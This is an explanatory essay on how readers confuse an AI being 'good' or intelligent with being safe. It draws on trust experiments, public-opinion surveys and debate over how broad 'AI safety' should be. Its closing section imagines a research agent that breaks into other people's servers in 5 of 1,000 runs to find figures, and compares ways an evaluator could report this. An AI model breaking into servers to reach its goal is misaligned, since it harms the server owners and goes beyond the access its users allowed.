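The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. An effect of 1.13 is large. If we picked one person at random from each OmegaAI group, the one who had read about its success would be the one who trusted OmegaAI more about four times out of five. The small fall in perceived danger is inconclusive.

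People who read that AI in general would become highly intelligent thought it both more trustworthy and more dangerous, which fits the argument from danger. But people who read about one successful product trusted it much more and did not think it was more dangerous. Anyone deciding whether to use a particular agent is in the same position as the second group.

Part of that effect may come from the story about OmegaAI. Finding a vaccine is both clever and good, and a system that invents proteins gives people a reason to distrust it. But in a third pilot with 362 people, Myers and Everett described no good deed, and participants still rated OmegaAI as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent" than they had before. Across their nine studies, with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a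 machine's intelligence.

Even the successful AI got morality ratings below the middle of the scale, so participants were not naive about it. The experiments also used the word "intelligent" rather than "good", and measured views on morality and trust more than views on safety. They make the false inference plausible, but they did not test whether calling a system "good" leads people to make it.

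Fluent answers can have a related effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people had more confidence in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Users can sometimes check whether an answer is accurate, but they have fewer chances to correct a mistaken belief about safety.

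### What people expect of AI

Surveys suggest that most people want AI to be safe and under control but don't assume that it is. In Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), 80% of about 3,100 American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of about 5,400 American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

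In Pew's question, control means having a say over whether AI affects one's life at all, which a stop button doesn't provide. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about something closer to controllability in autumn 2025. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. All three surveys were done before the break-ins of 2026.

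People can also tell ability and safety apart when a survey asks about them separately. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found more confidence in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety. This is consistent with the OmegaAI experiments, because someone may trust AI's ability more than its safety and still raise her opinion of its safety each time it impresses her.

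As in product liability law, people's expectations don't determine what developers owe them. But the surveys suggest that people already care about safety, so an evaluator doesn't need to persuade them to. They still lack a way to tell which systems are safe.

### How much "safe" should cover

If "good" includes "safe", readers also need to know what "safe" includes, and its meaning has grown. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses a term from psychology, "concept creep", for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children. It now also covers milder acts, some unintentional, and adults' behaviour at work and online.

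They compare current talk of AI safety with an older usage from safety science, which covers only harm to human health, property and the environment. The concept has since spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction. Trauma always counted, but researchers now also include milder harms, such as effects on mood and general wellbeing.

The older usage, like the Product Liability Directive, would leave out harms such as the lost place on the gym's waitlist. So a wider concept has clear advantages, and Fearnley and Habli think it encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people.

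But Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless". They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also being responsible for preventing discrimination and retraining laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by safety.

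Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a broad concept predates this warning but contains a partial answer to it. Their concept covers only work that aims to prevent or reduce harm, so questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or how AI could help people flourish, mostly fall outside it. They would also say that dividing harms into separate fields hides common causes. For example, a language model may produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both.

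Both sides could be right, because they have different purposes in mind. A broad concept suits a research field, where people with relevant knowledge might otherwise never meet. It is less suitable for a public verdict, because someone who reads only that an agent is "unsafe" can't tell whether it makes rude jokes or breaks into servers, which call for different precautions. Adding "safe" to the meaning of "good" makes this worse, since a system could then fail to be good in even more ways. An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating the specific harm.

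### Three ways to report on one agent

Suppose an evaluator has given the research agent 1,000 assignments. It found the right figure in 900 of them and broke into a server in 5. In 20 further runs she told it to stop, and it stopped promptly every time. Her public report could open in any of these ways:

1. "This is a good research agent."
2. "This is not a good research agent, because it sometimes breaks into other people's servers."
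3. "This agent found the right figure in 900 of 1,000 tests and broke into a server in 5. It stopped in all 20 tests in which we told it to. Do not give it open internet access unless a person approves unusual requests."

The first opening is the riskiest, even if the evaluator only means that the agent is good at research and describes the break-ins later. Readers who think an AI must be safe to be good will be misled, and other readers will learn nothing about the danger from it. It would also make a good advertisement for the developer.

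The second gives a warning and a reason. A developer who wants a better verdict has to deal with the break-ins. But readers don't learn that the agent is usually right, so the economist can't judge what she would give up by avoiding it. The developer may also dispute the word "good", which is easier than fixing the agent. If a newspaper drops everything after the comma, readers may think the agent is merely incompetent.

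People with different views of "good" can agree on every word of the third. It also includes advice for each reader on what to do, which the other two don't. But few readers know how to interpret the numbers. Five break-ins in 1,000 runs may sound negligible to someone who doesn't know how many people will use the agent. Readers may also take stopping 20 times out of 20 as perfect, though an agent that ignored one stop command in seven would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Headline writers are also likely to keep only the 90% figure.

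The evaluator could therefore put a short warning before the third version: "Finds figures well, but sometimes breaks into servers to get them." It fits in a headline, and anyone who quotes only the praise has to visibly cut the sentence. She could still award "good" as a formal grade, but only if someone independent has tested for specified harms and can withdraw the grade. Otherwise the grade would encourage the false inference.

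This advice relies on experiments about vaccines and car names, because nobody seems to have tested such sentences on readers. A simple test would be to show each version to a different, randomly chosen group and ask whether they would let the agent log in to their employer's systems. Researchers should also ask how likely it is that the agent could get past a server's defences, because a wording might make people cautious by making them think the agent is weak.
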